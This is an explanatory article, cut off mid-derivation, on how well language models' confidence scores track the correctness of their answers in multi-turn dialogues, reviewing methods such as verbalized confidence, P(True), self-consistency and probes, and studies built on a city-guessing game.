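# Can Language Models Tell When Their Current Answer Is Correct? Confidence in the Model's Own Answer and in the True Answer

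## What would it mean for a model to tell that its current answer is right?

A large language model writes text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Confidence estimation gives a model's answer a number between 0 and 1 that should track the chance that the answer is right. Developers want this score because models write false answers as fluently as true ones. If the score were trustworthy, a system could act on high-scoring answers and, for the rest, ask another question or call in a person. Most research on confidence estimation deals with one question and one answer. In a dialogue, the user adds information at each turn and the model may change its answer, so there is a new answer to score each time.

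In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built dialogues of this kind from a game in which the model has to guess a secret city. The four clues below come from one of their games, but the guesses are illustrative.

| Turn | History | New clue | Current answer | Gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | The city is in Asia | Tokyo | Bogor |
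| 2 | turn 1 | It lies inland | Delhi | Bogor |
| 3 | turns 1 and 2 | Its climate is tropical | Bengaluru | Bogor |
| 4 | turns 1 to 3 | It is in Southeast Asia | Bogor | Bogor |

A turn is one user message and the model's reply to it, and the history is everything said before it. The current answer is the one the model gives at this turn. The gold answer, or ground truth, is the one the dataset records as correct. In this example, the gold answer is Bogor, in Indonesia, at every turn, while the current answer changes. At turn 4 the model correctly answers Bogor, but partly by luck, because Chiang Mai in Thailand would fit all four clues just as well.

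Saying that a model can "tell" that Bogor is right and Bengaluru wrong means that some number obtainable from the model is reliably higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It need not imply anything about awareness.

### Confidence in an answer and uncertainty about a question

*Generating with Confidence* (Lin, Trivedi and Sun, 2023) distinguishes uncertainty from confidence, and later work has kept the distinction. Uncertainty, U(x), depends only on the input x and describes how widely the model's possible answers vary. Confidence, C(x, s), depends on the input and on one particular answer s. After the first clue, hundreds of cities remain possible, so the question has a single, high uncertainty, while Tokyo, Delhi and Bogor each have their own confidence value. In the paper's question-answering experiments, confidence predicted whether a given response was correct more reliably than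 uncertainty did.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, draw a related distinction between the chance that one response is correct and the chance that the model answers the question correctly when sampled again. Suppose the correct answer is Bogor, and a model gives it in four of ten attempts at the same prompt. Its expected accuracy on the question is 0.4. An ideal score for single responses would be 1 for the four that name Bogor and 0 for the other six. A score of 0.4 on all ten would exactly match the model's accuracy on the question, but it wouldn't help a user decide which of the ten to believe.

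### Five readings

*Confidence over Time* (2026) sorts methods for scoring a response into four families, by whether they use the model's output probabilities, its statements, agreement among repeated samples, or its internal states. Two of the five readings below, sequence likelihood and P(True), belong to the first family.

| Reading | What goes in | What comes out | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
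| Verbalized confidence | The history, an answer and a request for a rating | A number or phrase written by the model | Text only |
| Sequence likelihood | The history and the exact words of an answer | The average probability of those words | Token probabilities |
| Self-consistency | The history, submitted many times | The share of samples that match an answer | Text only, at the cost of many calls |
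| P(True) | The history, a proposed answer and the options "True" and "False" | The probability on "True" | Token probabilities |
| Probe | The model's hidden states | A classifier's estimate that the answer is correct | The model's internals, and labelled answers for training |

Verbalized confidence is the easiest measure to obtain and works with any chatbot, which matters because commercial providers often restrict access to token probabilities (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*). But it changes with the wording of the request. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, asked five small Qwen2.5 models for their confidence in three formats: a number from 0 to 100, one of five verbal labels, and a choice between answering and passing in which a wrong answer lost two points.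 If the formats measured one stable quantity, they should rank the answers in a similar order, and the researchers had set a minimum rank correlation of 0.60 in advance. The correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. In the numerical format, 13,121 of 15,000 replies were 90 or above, yet the models passed on 27% of those same items when wrong answers were penalized.

Those models have at most 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and larger ones can do better. Among the 15 frontier models in *ConfidenceBench*, Claude Opus 4.6 used the whole confidence scale and was right more often when its stated confidence was higher. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a confidence either near 25% or above 80% for nearly all its replies, and did worst of the 15.

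Sequence likelihood bypasses the model's statements about itself. For an answer r made of |r| tokens, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, a different team from the one behind the city game, compute

$$c = \exp\left(\frac{1}{|r|}\sum_{w \in r} \log p(w \mid \text{everything before } w)\right).$$

If "Bogor" consists of two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, the score is the square root of 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.60. Without this averaging, the score would shrink with every added token, which would penalise long answers. The score still depends on the exact wording, so "Bogor" and "The city is Bogor" receive different values even though they mean the same thing.

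Self-consistency comes closer to scoring an answer's meaning. The experimenter gives the model the same prompt repeatedly, say twenty times, with some randomness in how it chooses words, and calculates the fraction of samples that agree with the answer being scored. If seven of twenty name Bogor, Bogor scores 0.35. A person or program has to decide which differently worded samples count as the same answer.

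A probe reads the hidden states, the long lists of numbers that each layer of the network computes for each token. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, averages the last layer's states over the tokens of the answer and fits a logistic regression on first-turn answers whose correctness is known. The regression learns a weight for each number in the averaged list. A new answer's score is the weighted sum of its numbers, converted to a value between 0 and 1. Ghosh and colleagues instead took the state at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, so a probe there has no particular answer to score.

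The readings are not interchangeable. Tran applied four of them (all but self-consistency) to the same conversations. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, verbalized confidence fell as the user kept talking, while sequence likelihood often rose on the same turns. A finding about "the model's confidence" is therefore about one reading of it, and two studies that use different readings may disagree without either being wrong.

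### Where the question started

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They had models of up to 52 billion parameters answer a question, then showed the model the question again with the proposed answer and two options, (A) True and (B) False. P(True) is the probability that the model put on (A). On trivia, arithmetic, mathematical word problems and programming tasks, answers that scored above 0.5 were correct far more often than the model's answers overall, and the advantage grew with model size. The scores bunched around 0.5 and matched accuracy poorly when the prompt had no worked examples, but they matched it reasonably well when it had twenty. Showing the model five of its own attempts before it judged one of them also helped, mainly on short answers.

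Kadavath and colleagues add in a footnote that a model has no explicit way to distinguish text it wrote from text someone else supplied. An experimenter can therefore put any answer in the slot for the proposed answer, even one the model never gave. Zhang and colleagues later used the same slot in the city game and added a variant, P(Sufficient), in which the model judges whether the clues establish exactly the proposed answer.

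The 2022 study also trained models to predict "P(IK)", the probability that "I know" the answer, without seeing a proposed answer. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model's P(IK) was 18%. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho hall was placed before the question, although no training had covered such articles. This is an early example of confidence rising with relevant evidence, but it concerns the model's ability to answer the question rather than the truth of any one answer.

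Most of these results hold for models that have only been pretrained, which means trained to predict text. The assistants people use are trained further, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards preferred responses. Kadavath and colleagues found that one such model was badly miscalibrated, and that flattening its probabilities by one fixed amount largely corrected this. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested models from 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, using a form of self-consistency that groups samples by meaning. Pretrained models that replied in a word or a sentence were well calibrated, but instruction-tuned models and models that reasoned step by step before answering were not reliably so.

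Their explanation starts with a pretrained model that puts 70% of its samples on its most common answer, which is right only 60% of the time. Shifting some probability away from that answer would improve the model's predictions of text, and pretraining rewards such improvements, so it should already have made this one. The argument works only if the model can predict, before it writes the first word, how its answers will be distributed. Long reasoning breaks that condition, because the answer depends on steps the model has yet to write. Only part of the argument is formally proved, and the rest relies on weaker theorems and the experiments, but it gives a good reason not to assume that the optimism of 2022 applies to present-day assistants.

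### Matching accuracy, and separating right from wrong

A score is calibrated if it agrees with frequency: of all answers given 70% confidence, 70% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number of answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b - \mathrm{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

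Here n is the number of answers and n_b is the number in bin b. In an invented example, a model gives ten answers. It assigns a confidence of 0.9 to five of them, of which three are right, and 0.5 to the other five, of which two are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.1, and each bin holds half the answers, so the ECE is 0.20, where zero would be perfect.

Discrimination depends only on how the scores rank the answers. The usual measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. The same ten answers form 25 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. The right answer scores higher in 9 pairs, ties in 12 and scores lower in 4, so the AUROC is (9 + 6)/25 = 0.60, slightly better than the 0.5 expected from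 random scores.

Suppose the model gives 0.5 to all ten answers. Half of them are right, so the ECE is a perfect 0, but the AUROC is 0.5, which means the score doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. If the model instead gives 0.2 to every right answer and 0.1 to every wrong one, the AUROC is a perfect 1 but the ECE is 0.45. *CALIBER* (2026) reports both measures because either can be perfect while the other is poor.

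A nearly flat score occurs in real data. Ghosh and colleagues compared rescaled verbalized confidence with agreement among ten samples on 842 questions, of which the models got about 28% right. Verbalized confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068, because it stayed near the average accuracy. But agreement had twice the resolution, which measures how far accuracy in the different confidence bins departs from the overall average. The ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For a probe on the same questions, it rose from 0.034 with ten bins to 0.050 with fifteen, though the scores were the same. In dialogues, answers can also be grouped by how much of the dialogue has passed, as in the variant called InfoECE.

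### One scoring function, two answers to score

Nothing in the definition of C(x, s) requires s to be the answer the model gave. Let x be the dialogue up to and including the latest clue. If s is the current answer, the result is self-relative confidence. If s is the gold answer, it is ground-truth-relative confidence. In the city game Zhang and colleagues computed both at every turn with the same scoring functions. With invented numbers, the Bogor dialogue might look like this:

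| Turn | Current answer | Confidence in the current answer | Confidence in Bogor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tokyo | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| 2 | Delhi | 0.45 | 0.03 |
| 3 | Bengaluru | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 4 | Bogor | 0.35 | 0.35 |

At turn 4 the columns agree, because both now score the same city. Before that they describe different things, and the difference shows in monotonicity, the tendency of a score to rise from turn to turn. Kendall's tau measures it by comparing every pair of turns in a dialogue of L turns:

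$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that rise} - \text{pairs that fall}}{L(L-1)/2}$$

Four turns make six pairs. Confidence in the current answer rises from turn 1 to each later turn and falls in the other three pairs, so tau is 0. Confidence in Bogor rises in all six pairs, so tau is 1. A tau of 0 for the current answer doesn't necessarily reflect badly on the model, because the column covers four different cities and a model may reasonably be less sure of Bengaluru than it was of Delhi. A high tau for the current answer doesn't show accuracy either, since a model that grew steadily surer of Tokyo would score 1. Ties also pull tau toward zero. Stated confidences of 90, 90, 90 and 95 never fall, but their tau is only 0.5.

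The way confidence is measured affects what ground-truth-relative confidence can detect. Under self-consistency, Bogor scores 0 until at least one sample gives it as the answer, however close the model may be to finding it. P(True) scores each proposed answer separately, so Bogor and Bengaluru can both get 0.9 at the same turn. A high P(True) for the gold answer therefore does not by itself mean that it scores higher than the alternatives.

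A system can compute self-relative confidence from the dialogue and the model's own answer, both of which are available while a user is typing. An answer key is needed only to check whether the scores are calibrated, or whether they separate right answers from wrong ones. A developer can do this check beforehand on test questions, then use the score on questions without a key. A probe likewise needs labels only for training. Ground-truth-relative confidence takes the gold answer as an input, so it can't be computed without a key and can be used only in research where the correct answers are known.

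### Three separate questions

We can ask whether a model's confidence matches its average accuracy, whether it is higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and whether confidence in the true answer rises as the model gets more evidence. The answers can differ for the same model. In *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026) gave models a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from related experiments. A hypothesis might be that a certain drug lowers the activity of a certain gene in a certain line of cancer cells. Half of the hypotheses were true, and the models had to state the probability that each one was.

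The frontier models Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were poorly calibrated. They stated probabilities that were too low, and their Brier scores (the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0) were not significantly better than always answering 50%. They did separate true hypotheses from false ones, with AUROCs of 0.75 and 0.74. In every model tested, confidence in the true label rose with the number of results. The task is easier than the city game in one respect. With only two possible answers, any confidence a model loses in the wrong one goes to the right one, whereas a model that doubts Bengaluru can shift its confidence to Chiang Mai as easily as to Bogor. Igoe and colleagues could also correct much of the miscalibration afterwards by rescaling the stated probabilities, without changing the AUROC, but they needed the true labels to fit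 the rescaling.

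## Does confidence in the model's own answer follow its accuracy as clues arrive?

The city game study gives the most direct evidence. Zhang and colleagues argue that if every turn adds useful information, a good confidence score should match the model's accuracy at each stage of the dialogue and rise as the dialogue goes on. They tested five confidence measures against both standards on four sets of dialogues.

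### The dialogues

Two of the sets are guessing games adapted from *LMRL Gym* (2023), a collection of dialogue tasks for language models. In Twenty Questions (20Q), a player identifies a secret object by asking yes-or-no questions. In Guess My City (GUESS), the questions can be open-ended. When two language models play these games freely, early questions may be irrelevant or misleading, in which case there is no reason to expect confidence to rise. Zhang and colleagues therefore gave the secret to one model, the hinter, and had it provide a helpful but not too obvious clue at each turn. A second model, the guesser, gave its best guess and indicated whether other answers still fitted. A dialogue ended when the guesser was right and judged that nothing else fitted. The researchers discarded dialogues that never reached this point, leaving 1,848 turns about 226 objects and 1,625 turns about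 223 cities, or seven to eight turns per secret.

They then replayed the same dialogues to every model under test, so the models didn't choose the questions and all got the same evidence. At each turn a model read the clues so far and made a guess, and the researchers measured its confidence in that guess. The sample prompts in the paper leave out the model's earlier guesses, which removes the pressure to stay consistent that a real conversation can create.

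Keeping only solved dialogues makes the test easier to pass, because each one leads to its answer and steadily rising confidence is always appropriate. Real users also give wrong or irrelevant clues. A model whose confidence rose with every clue, useful or not, would do well on these dialogues but badly with those users.

The other two sets come from quizbowl, a trivia contest in which a moderator reads clues from hardest to easiest and players interrupt as soon as they know the answer. Unlike the early clues in GUESS, the first clue of a quizbowl question already fits only one answer, and later clues make it easier to recognise. For the TRICKME set, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018), in *Trick Me If You Can*, had trivia enthusiasts write questions that fooled computer systems but looked ordinary to people. The newer set, from Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025), in *GRACE*, has 243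 questions. Its writers saw GPT-3.5's guess and confidence after every sentence and tried to keep the model wrong until the last two. Their instructions encouraged early clues that drew confident wrong guesses, so some of the overconfidence researchers find on GRACE results from this design.

Zhang and colleagues tested two sizes each of Meta's Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters) and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 (7 and 72 billion). All four are open models from 2024 and are far weaker than today's best. Their accuracy, averaged over all turns, was 13% to 19% on GUESS, 25% to 34% on 20Q, 27% to 48% on GRACE and 34% to 54% on TRICKME.

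### Calibration at each stage of a dialogue

Dialogues differ in length, so turn 4 may be the end of one and the middle of another. InfoECE, the study's measure of calibration, handles this by dividing the turn number by the length of the dialogue, which puts turn 4 of 8 at 0.5. It sorts all turns into B bins by this fraction and averages the gap between accuracy and confidence over the bins:

$$\mathrm{InfoECE} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\bigl|\,\mathrm{accuracy}_b-\mathrm{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

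For example, if one dialogue has six turns, another has two, and B is 2, each bin holds three turns of the first dialogue and one of the second.

| | First half of the dialogue | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the four answers | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 |
| Average confidence | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Right answers | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Gap | 0.15 | 0.25 |

The InfoECE is the average of the two gaps, 0.20. It doesn't depend on which answers in a bin are right. It would be 0.20 whether the two right answers in the second half had the highest confidence or the lowest, although the confidence scores would be useful in the first case and misleading in the other.

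A program could do perfectly on both of the study's metrics without looking at the answers, by outputting the average accuracy for each stage of the dialogue. Its InfoECE would be 0, and its Kendall's tau would be 1 if accuracy rose at every stage. Zhang and colleagues report no AUROC, so their results show whether average confidence follows average accuracy, but not whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones at the same stage.

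*Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep* (Zhang and colleagues) uses ECE@T, which calculates a separate ECE for each turn number. Ordinary ECE groups answers by confidence, so a group of confident answers that were mostly wrong would add to it. However, ECE@T mixes the last turns of short dialogues with the middle turns of long ones.

### Asking whether the clues are enough

Four of the five scores are versions of verbalized confidence, self-consistency and P(True). For verbalized confidence, the researchers asked the model for a number from 0 to 100, either directly or after step-by-step reasoning. For the fifth score, P(Sufficient), they used their own question about whether the clues establish exactly the proposed answer. Option A is yes, and option B is no, which covers clues that are too few, allow alternatives or contradict the answer. The score is the probability the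 model puts on A.

After the four clues in the Bogor dialogue, P(True) should reflect the chance that the secret city is Bogor. P(Sufficient) should be low, because the clues haven't ruled out Chiang Mai. Zhang and colleagues intend P(Sufficient) to separate a lucky guess from an answer that the evidence supports.

A perfect P(Sufficient) would be underconfident until the clues ruled out every alternative. Suppose they leave two equally likely cities. A model that picks one will be right half the time, so a calibrated confidence is 0.5, but a perfect P(Sufficient) would be 0 because the clues don't yet settle the answer. If a model is usually overconfident, asking this stricter question may bring its scores closer to its accuracy just by lowering them, whether or not the model weighs the clues well.

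The question means something different on GRACE. Its writers made each clue point to a single answer by itself, so the first clue would be enough for a player with perfect knowledge. If P(Sufficient) rises as more clues arrive, it must be because the model recognises the answer more easily, since there were no real alternatives to eliminate.

Medical diagnosis is closer to the city game. In *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a patient who reports stomach pain and fever. Food poisoning fits these symptoms and may be the right diagnosis, but appendicitis and a urinary tract infection fit them too. They conclude that a medical confidence score should reflect both whether the diagnosis is correct and whether the patient has supplied enough information.

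### Average confidence is usually far too high

The table gives results for the two larger models on one guessing game and one quiz set. The first number in each cell is InfoECE in percentage points, where lower is better, and the second is tau for the current answer.

| | Llama 70B, GUESS | Llama 70B, GRACE | Qwen 72B, GUESS | Qwen 72B, GRACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, direct | 65.5 / 0.17 | 39.1 / 0.47 | 67.0 / 0.53 | 43.2 / 0.73 |
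| Verbalized, after reasoning | 70.2 / 0.18 | 96.0 / 0.61 | 64.6 / 0.79 | 46.5 / 0.73 |
| Self-consistency | 56.9 / 0.03 | 15.9 / 0.41 | 68.9 / 0.13 | 32.4 / 0.49 |
| P(True) | 80.0 / 0.03 | 37.0 / 0.59 | 57.6 / 0.55 | 31.9 / 0.64 |
| P(Sufficient) | 5.3 / 0.82 | 11.5 / 0.67 | 28.3 / 0.84 | 32.9 / 0.66 |
| Accuracy | 18.6% | 48.3% | 16.1% | 47.5% |

Verbalized confidence and P(True) mostly have an InfoECE between 40 and 80 across all models and datasets. On GUESS, Llama 70B typically assigned about 90% probability to "True" for guesses that were right less than a fifth of the time. Asking for reasoning first didn't reliably help.

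The InfoECE of 96.0 for Llama 70B on GRACE in the table is almost certainly an error. If the model had stated 100% confidence at every turn, its InfoECE would have been about 52, because it was right on 48% of turns. To reach 96, its confidence would have had to be near zero where its accuracy was near perfect, and near 100% where its accuracy was near zero, which is impossible if both rise over the dialogue. Two of the TRICKME results for confidence after reasoning (87.7 for Llama 8B and 81.0 for Llama 70B) have the same problem.

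P(Sufficient) had the lowest InfoECE in nine of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, including six of the eight on the guessing games. Its best result was 5.27, for Llama 70B on GUESS. The paper's appendix gives 34.70 for the same setting, but the two Llama models seem to be swapped there. Zhang and colleagues also report an average P(Sufficient) of 34.80 and an accuracy of 33.87 for Llama 70B on 20Q, which fit the main table's InfoECE of 13.05 far better than the appendix's 40.29. P(Sufficient) was much worse calibrated for the other three models, with an InfoECE between 24 and 46.

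Self-consistency was best in four of the eight combinations on the quiz sets, but did badly on GUESS. Ren and colleagues describe a likely reason in their medical tests. Given a patient with a fever and no other symptoms, a model names flu in nearly every sample because flu is common in its training data, when it should spread its samples over flu, colds and pneumonia. In the same way, a model told only that a city is in Asia might answer "Tokyo" in most of twenty samples, so the samples agree even though the evidence is thin.

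Ren and colleagues also show that average confidence can follow accuracy without showing which answers are right. They gave Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 the information in 583 patient cases from three datasets in six steps, from 1% to 100%. GPT-4.1's average stated confidence rose closely with its accuracy, with correlations between 0.98 and 0.99. But on MedQA, a set based on medical licensing exams, stated confidence did poorly at separating right diagnoses from wrong ones, and methods based on agreement among samples did best. A correlation over six averages is also a weak test, because it could be close to 1 even if accuracy rose from 20% to 60% while confidence rose only from 90% to 95%.

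### Whether confidence rises

Confidence in the current answer generally rose in the city-game study, though by very different amounts. P(Sufficient) had the highest tau in eight of the 16 combinations, seven of them with Llama models. With Qwen models, verbalized confidence usually rose more consistently. The results were weakest on the guessing games, where self-consistency with Llama 70B had a tau of 0.03 on GUESS, and Llama 8B's direct verbalized confidence fell slightly more often than it rose.

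A high tau often came with poor calibration. Qwen 72B's stated confidence on GRACE had a tau of 0.73 but an InfoECE of 43, because it started too high and then rose. When Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in the gold answer at every turn, instead of in the model's own answer, tau increased for every method.

Sung and colleagues found a less encouraging pattern on GRACE. They ran live matches between human teams and models, in which a model interrupted once the probability of its answer passed a fixed threshold. They also compared how often people and models were confident enough to interrupt when their current guess was right. As more clues came in, this became more likely for people and less likely for models. Tau can still be positive on the same questions because it covers wrong guesses as well as right ones, so confidence can rise overall without rising for right answers.

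### Replacing a clue with an empty one

Confidence might rise simply because the dialogue is getting longer. To test this, Zhang and colleagues took dialogues from the two guessing games and replaced the latest clue with a question and answer that carried no information. For a city, the replacement might establish that people live there. For an object, one of the replacements was "Is it what it is?", answered "Yes". The researchers then compared confidence before the clue, after the empty clue and after the real one. An ideal score would stay level after the empty clue. These are the averages on GUESS, in percent:

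| | P(True): before | Empty clue | Real clue | P(Sufficient): before | Empty clue | Real clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 73.6 | 85.4 | 83.3 | 44.2 | 45.9 | 54.0 |
| Llama 70B | 88.2 | 88.1 | 95.2 | 14.3 | 3.0 | 27.6 |
| Qwen 7B | 39.7 | 35.9 | 50.0 | 41.4 | 20.0 | 45.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 52.0 | 66.6 | 81.3 | 65.0 | 53.2 | 52.0 |

With Qwen 72B, an empty clue raised P(True) by 14.61 points, half as much as a real clue did. With Llama 8B, an empty clue raised it more than a real clue did. But the effect depends on the game, and on 20Q empty clues lowered P(True) by about 4 points on average.

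P(Sufficient) separated the two kinds of clue better. Across both games, it rose after real clues in seven of eight cases and fell after empty clues in seven of eight. Zhang and colleagues interpret these falls as a penalty for useless information and as proof that the score tracks evidence. But an empty clue doesn't change the evidence, so a score that tracked only evidence would stay the same, whereas Qwen 7B's halved. Lowering confidence after an empty clue is an error, though a safer one than raising it, as P(True) did. Perhaps the model treats a pointless reply as a sign that the clues are poor.

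P(Sufficient) failed the test outright in one case, Qwen 72B on GUESS, where it fell by 11.80 points after an empty clue and by 12.98 after a real one. Some falls after a real clue are reasonable, because the clue may rule out the model's previous guess and the model may trust its new one less. Even so, the score did not distinguish the useful clue from the empty one. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless write in the published abstract that P(Sufficient) tracks the build-up of evidence "robustly".

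Verbalized confidence was erratic. The direct version fell by 9.29 points for Qwen 7B after real clues on GUESS, and by 5.34 points after empty clues on 20Q. Tran found that the same model's stated confidence fell even when its accuracy was level or rising. Self-consistency usually changed little after an empty clue and rose after a real one, but for Llama 8B on 20Q it rose by 4.82 points after the empty clue and 6.33 after the real one.

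Five scores, four models and two games give 40 comparisons for each kind of clue. Real clues produced a statistically significant change in 27 comparisons, and empty clues did so in 18. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about two. Much of the movement in these scores therefore comes from something other than new information.

### The same clues in one prompt

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether it matters that the clues arrive one at a time. At each turn, they had a model condense the clues so far into a sentence or two, then gave this summary to the tested model in a single prompt. Using the summary changed accuracy in the guessing games by less than one percentage point on average. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) had found a much larger effect, with performance falling by 30% to 40% on average when users spread the details of a task over several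 turns. The effect may be smaller in the guessing games because they need little of the calculation that some of those earlier tasks involved.

Confidence changed much more than accuracy. On 20Q, Qwen 7B's average P(Sufficient) fell from 63.13 in the dialogue to 13.23 with the summary, and Llama 70B's fell from 34.80 to 15.30. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the score depends on cues from the turn-by-turn structure, which the summary removes. If so, those cues have little to do with correctness, since accuracy barely changed. Qwen 7B was right about a quarter of the time on 20Q, so its score was much too high in the dialogue and too low with the summary.

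Other scores moved in both directions. On GUESS, Llama 8B's P(True) fell from 80.66 to 51.58 with the summary, while Llama 70B's directly stated confidence rose from 80.63 to 87.65 without a matching gain in accuracy. A developer who calibrated any of these scores on single prompts would have to recheck it before using it in dialogue.

### Newer models

No comparable study has tested current frontier models on the guessing games, but two studies from 2026 examine parts of the question. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) tracked stated confidence over five turns in Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude's confidence fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points, contrary to the preregistered prediction that confidence would rise during a conversation. The changes in the other two models were not statistically significant. The study had only 15 observations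 per model, and on factual and technical questions all three models started at about 98% to 100%, so their confidence could hardly rise.

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, search the web as research agents and state their confidence at each step. An agent halfway through a search has no current answer to score, so the researchers compared its confidence with whether its final answer was right. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. Confidence at that point barely distinguished the runs that would succeed from those that would fail (AUROC at most 0.60). At the final step, the AUROC was 0.85.

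Li and colleagues attribute the difference to agents changing direction. On one set of questions, agents abandoned their line of search at least once in 87% of runs, and confidence in an abandoned line is a poor guide to the answer that eventually replaces it. In command-line coding tasks, where agents changed course less often, AUROC at the halfway point was higher, between 0.66 and 0.78 for the three models tested. In the research tasks, final confidence was 15 points above its earlier average in successful runs and 6 points below it in failed ones. Most runs failed, so average confidence fell to 65% by the end, even as confidence became a much better guide to which answers were right.

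## What changes when confidence is measured on the true answer, and what does that prove?

Zhang and colleagues measured confidence in the true answer by substituting it for the model's proposed answer, leaving the dialogue and wording otherwise unchanged. If the model guessed Delhi at turn 2 of the Bogor dialogue, the prompt would present Bogor as the proposed answer for the model to rate instead. Self-consistency needs no new prompt, because the researchers can count how many of the sampled answers are Bogor.

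The scores for the gold answer rose more steadily than those for the current answer. This table gives tau for the two larger models on the guessing games, first for the current answer and then for the gold answer.

| | Llama 70B, 20Q | Llama 70B, GUESS | Qwen 72B, 20Q | Qwen 72B, GUESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, direct | 0.18 / 0.44 | 0.17 / −0.11 | 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.53 / 0.74 |
| Verbalized, after reasoning | 0.34 / 0.36 | 0.18 / 0.02 | 0.72 / 0.83 | 0.79 / 0.86 |
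| Self-consistency | 0.29 / 0.66 | 0.03 / 0.63 | 0.29 / 0.65 | 0.13 / 0.61 |
| P(True) | 0.41 / 0.63 | 0.03 / 0.26 | 0.69 / 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.71 |
| P(Sufficient) | 0.48 / 0.92 | 0.82 / 0.87 | 0.67 / 0.90 | 0.84 / 0.94 |

Four models, five scores and four datasets make 80 such pairs, and tau was higher for the gold answer in 74 of them. The six exceptions all involved verbalized confidence. In the worst case, Llama 70B's directly stated confidence in the true city fell slightly more often than it rose. P(Sufficient) had the highest tau for the gold answer in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, compared with eight for the current answer.

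The average gain over all 80 pairs is 0.17. By method, the average is 0.28 for self-consistency, 0.19 for P(Sufficient), 0.15 for both P(True) and directly stated confidence, and 0.06 for confidence stated after reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues conclude only that models "can partially recognize when current hints align with the correct answer", and they add that real applications have no ground truth to score. The gap between the two taus does not by itself prove the stronger claim that the model has some grasp of the true answer before it can produce it, and that its confidence in its own guesses hides this. Several ordinary features of the measurement would widen the gap even if the model had no such grasp.

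### An ideal reasoner shows the same gap

Suppose only four cities are possible. After the first clue, that the city is in Asia, a reasoner gives Tokyo a probability of 0.50, Delhi 0.22, Bengaluru 0.18 and Bogor 0.10. Each later clue rules out one city, and the reasoner rescales the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1. Bayes' rule requires this rescaling when clues only rule cities out.

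| Turn | Clue | Tokyo | Delhi | Bengaluru | Bogor | Confidence in the best guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asia | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 2 | Inland | 0 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.44 |
| 3 | Tropical | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| 4 | Southeast Asia | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Confidence in the best guess falls once, from 0.50 to 0.44, so it rises across five of the six pairs of turns and falls across one, which gives a tau of 0.67. Confidence in Bogor rises throughout, so its tau is 1. Both taus come from the same table of probabilities, and the reasoner has made no mistakes and has no hidden knowledge that the answer is Bogor.

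The gap arises because a true clue never rules out the true city, Bogor, but may rule out the best guess. Each elimination therefore increases Bogor's share of the remaining probability. If the leading city has probability a and the runner-up has b, removing the leader gives the runner-up b/(1 − a), which is lower than a whenever b is less than a(1 − a). At turn 2, Delhi's 0.22 is below 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25, so confidence in the best guess falls. At turn 3, Bengaluru's 0.36 is above 0.44 × 0.56 ≈ 0.25, so confidence rises.

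Real clues often make a city less likely without excluding it. Francetich and Kreps (2014), in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, prove a result that covers those clues too. Let π be the probability that the reasoner gives to the true state before the next signal. Let ρⱼ be the probability of signal j if that state is true, and λⱼ the probability of signal j averaged over all the states the reasoner considers possible. By Bayes' rule, the true state has probability πρⱼ/λⱼ after signal j. The signals really arrive with probabilities ρⱼ, so the expected value is

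$$\sum_j \rho_j\,\frac{\pi\rho_j}{\lambda_j} = \pi\sum_j \frac{\rho_j^2}{\lambda_j}.$$

It remains to show that the last sum is at least 1. Since the ρⱼ add up to 1 and so do the λⱼ,

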